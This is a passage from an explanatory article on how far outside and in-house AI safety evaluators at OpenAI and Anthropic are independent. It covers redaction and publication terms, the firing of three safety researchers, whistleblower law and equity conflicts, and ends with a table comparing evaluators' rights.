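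OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms OpenAI announced, it can also ask Apollo to delay publication. A short delay might give OpenAI time to fix a security flaw, but a delay until after a launch could make a warning about the new model useless.

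Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an in-house evaluator told Apollo that executives had cut a test short, Apollo might have to leave that out of its report, although it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive discussion with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors,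 and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

These terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised outsiders in September. None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Transluce may come closer to that in an eight-week study with OpenAI, planned for early 2027, which includes information on how evaluation results affect releases.

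#### Protection for people who object

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers believed OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

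Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it couldn't make public, and the researchers have an interest in defending their reputations. But if Korbak's account is accurate, his former colleagues can't know which conversations with outside evaluators might get them fired. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the researchers warned the firings were having a chilling effect. Written reasons for a firing and an appeal to someone outside management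 would protect evaluators while still letting a company fire people who leak secrets.

California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against employees who assess serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the law. An evaluator who complains only that a test was too short might not be protected, because they haven't yet found a specific danger.

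#### Equity

Evaluators who own shares in their employer can lose money if they find something that stops a release. Below *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called avoiding this conflict a basic precaution. An Anthropic employee replied that equity barely affected their decisions and that their social environment biased them more. Another commenter suggested that owning shares might make an employee more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know the employee had something to lose too.

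Carlsmith accepted the equity for now, partly because he could donate some of it. He also raised the possibility of paying safety staff entirely in cash, at a level comparable to their colleagues' total pay. This would remove the direct financial conflict without making safety jobs less attractive, although evaluators would still depend on the company for their salaries.

Anthropic seems to accept the principle of financial independence for outside evaluators. Its conditions for them include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

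#### What in-house staff lack

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | In-house evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed testing time | No minimum announced | Four months for the whole project | No minimum in the companies' frameworks |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced | None in the companies' frameworks |
| Right to publish | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions and limits on using what staff say | Company decides what to publish |
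| Freedom to object publicly | Can dispute redactions | Can explain the effect of redactions | Some legal protection for reporting serious dangers |

In-house evaluators have other advantages, including earlier access to models and daily contact with the people who build them. But the published documents don't guarantee them any of the four terms in full. A candidate has the most bargaining power before accepting the job, which is when Carlsmith settled what he could write. The easiest request for a company to grant would be that every summary of an evaluator's work include the length of the test and the evaluator's own statement of the test's limits.
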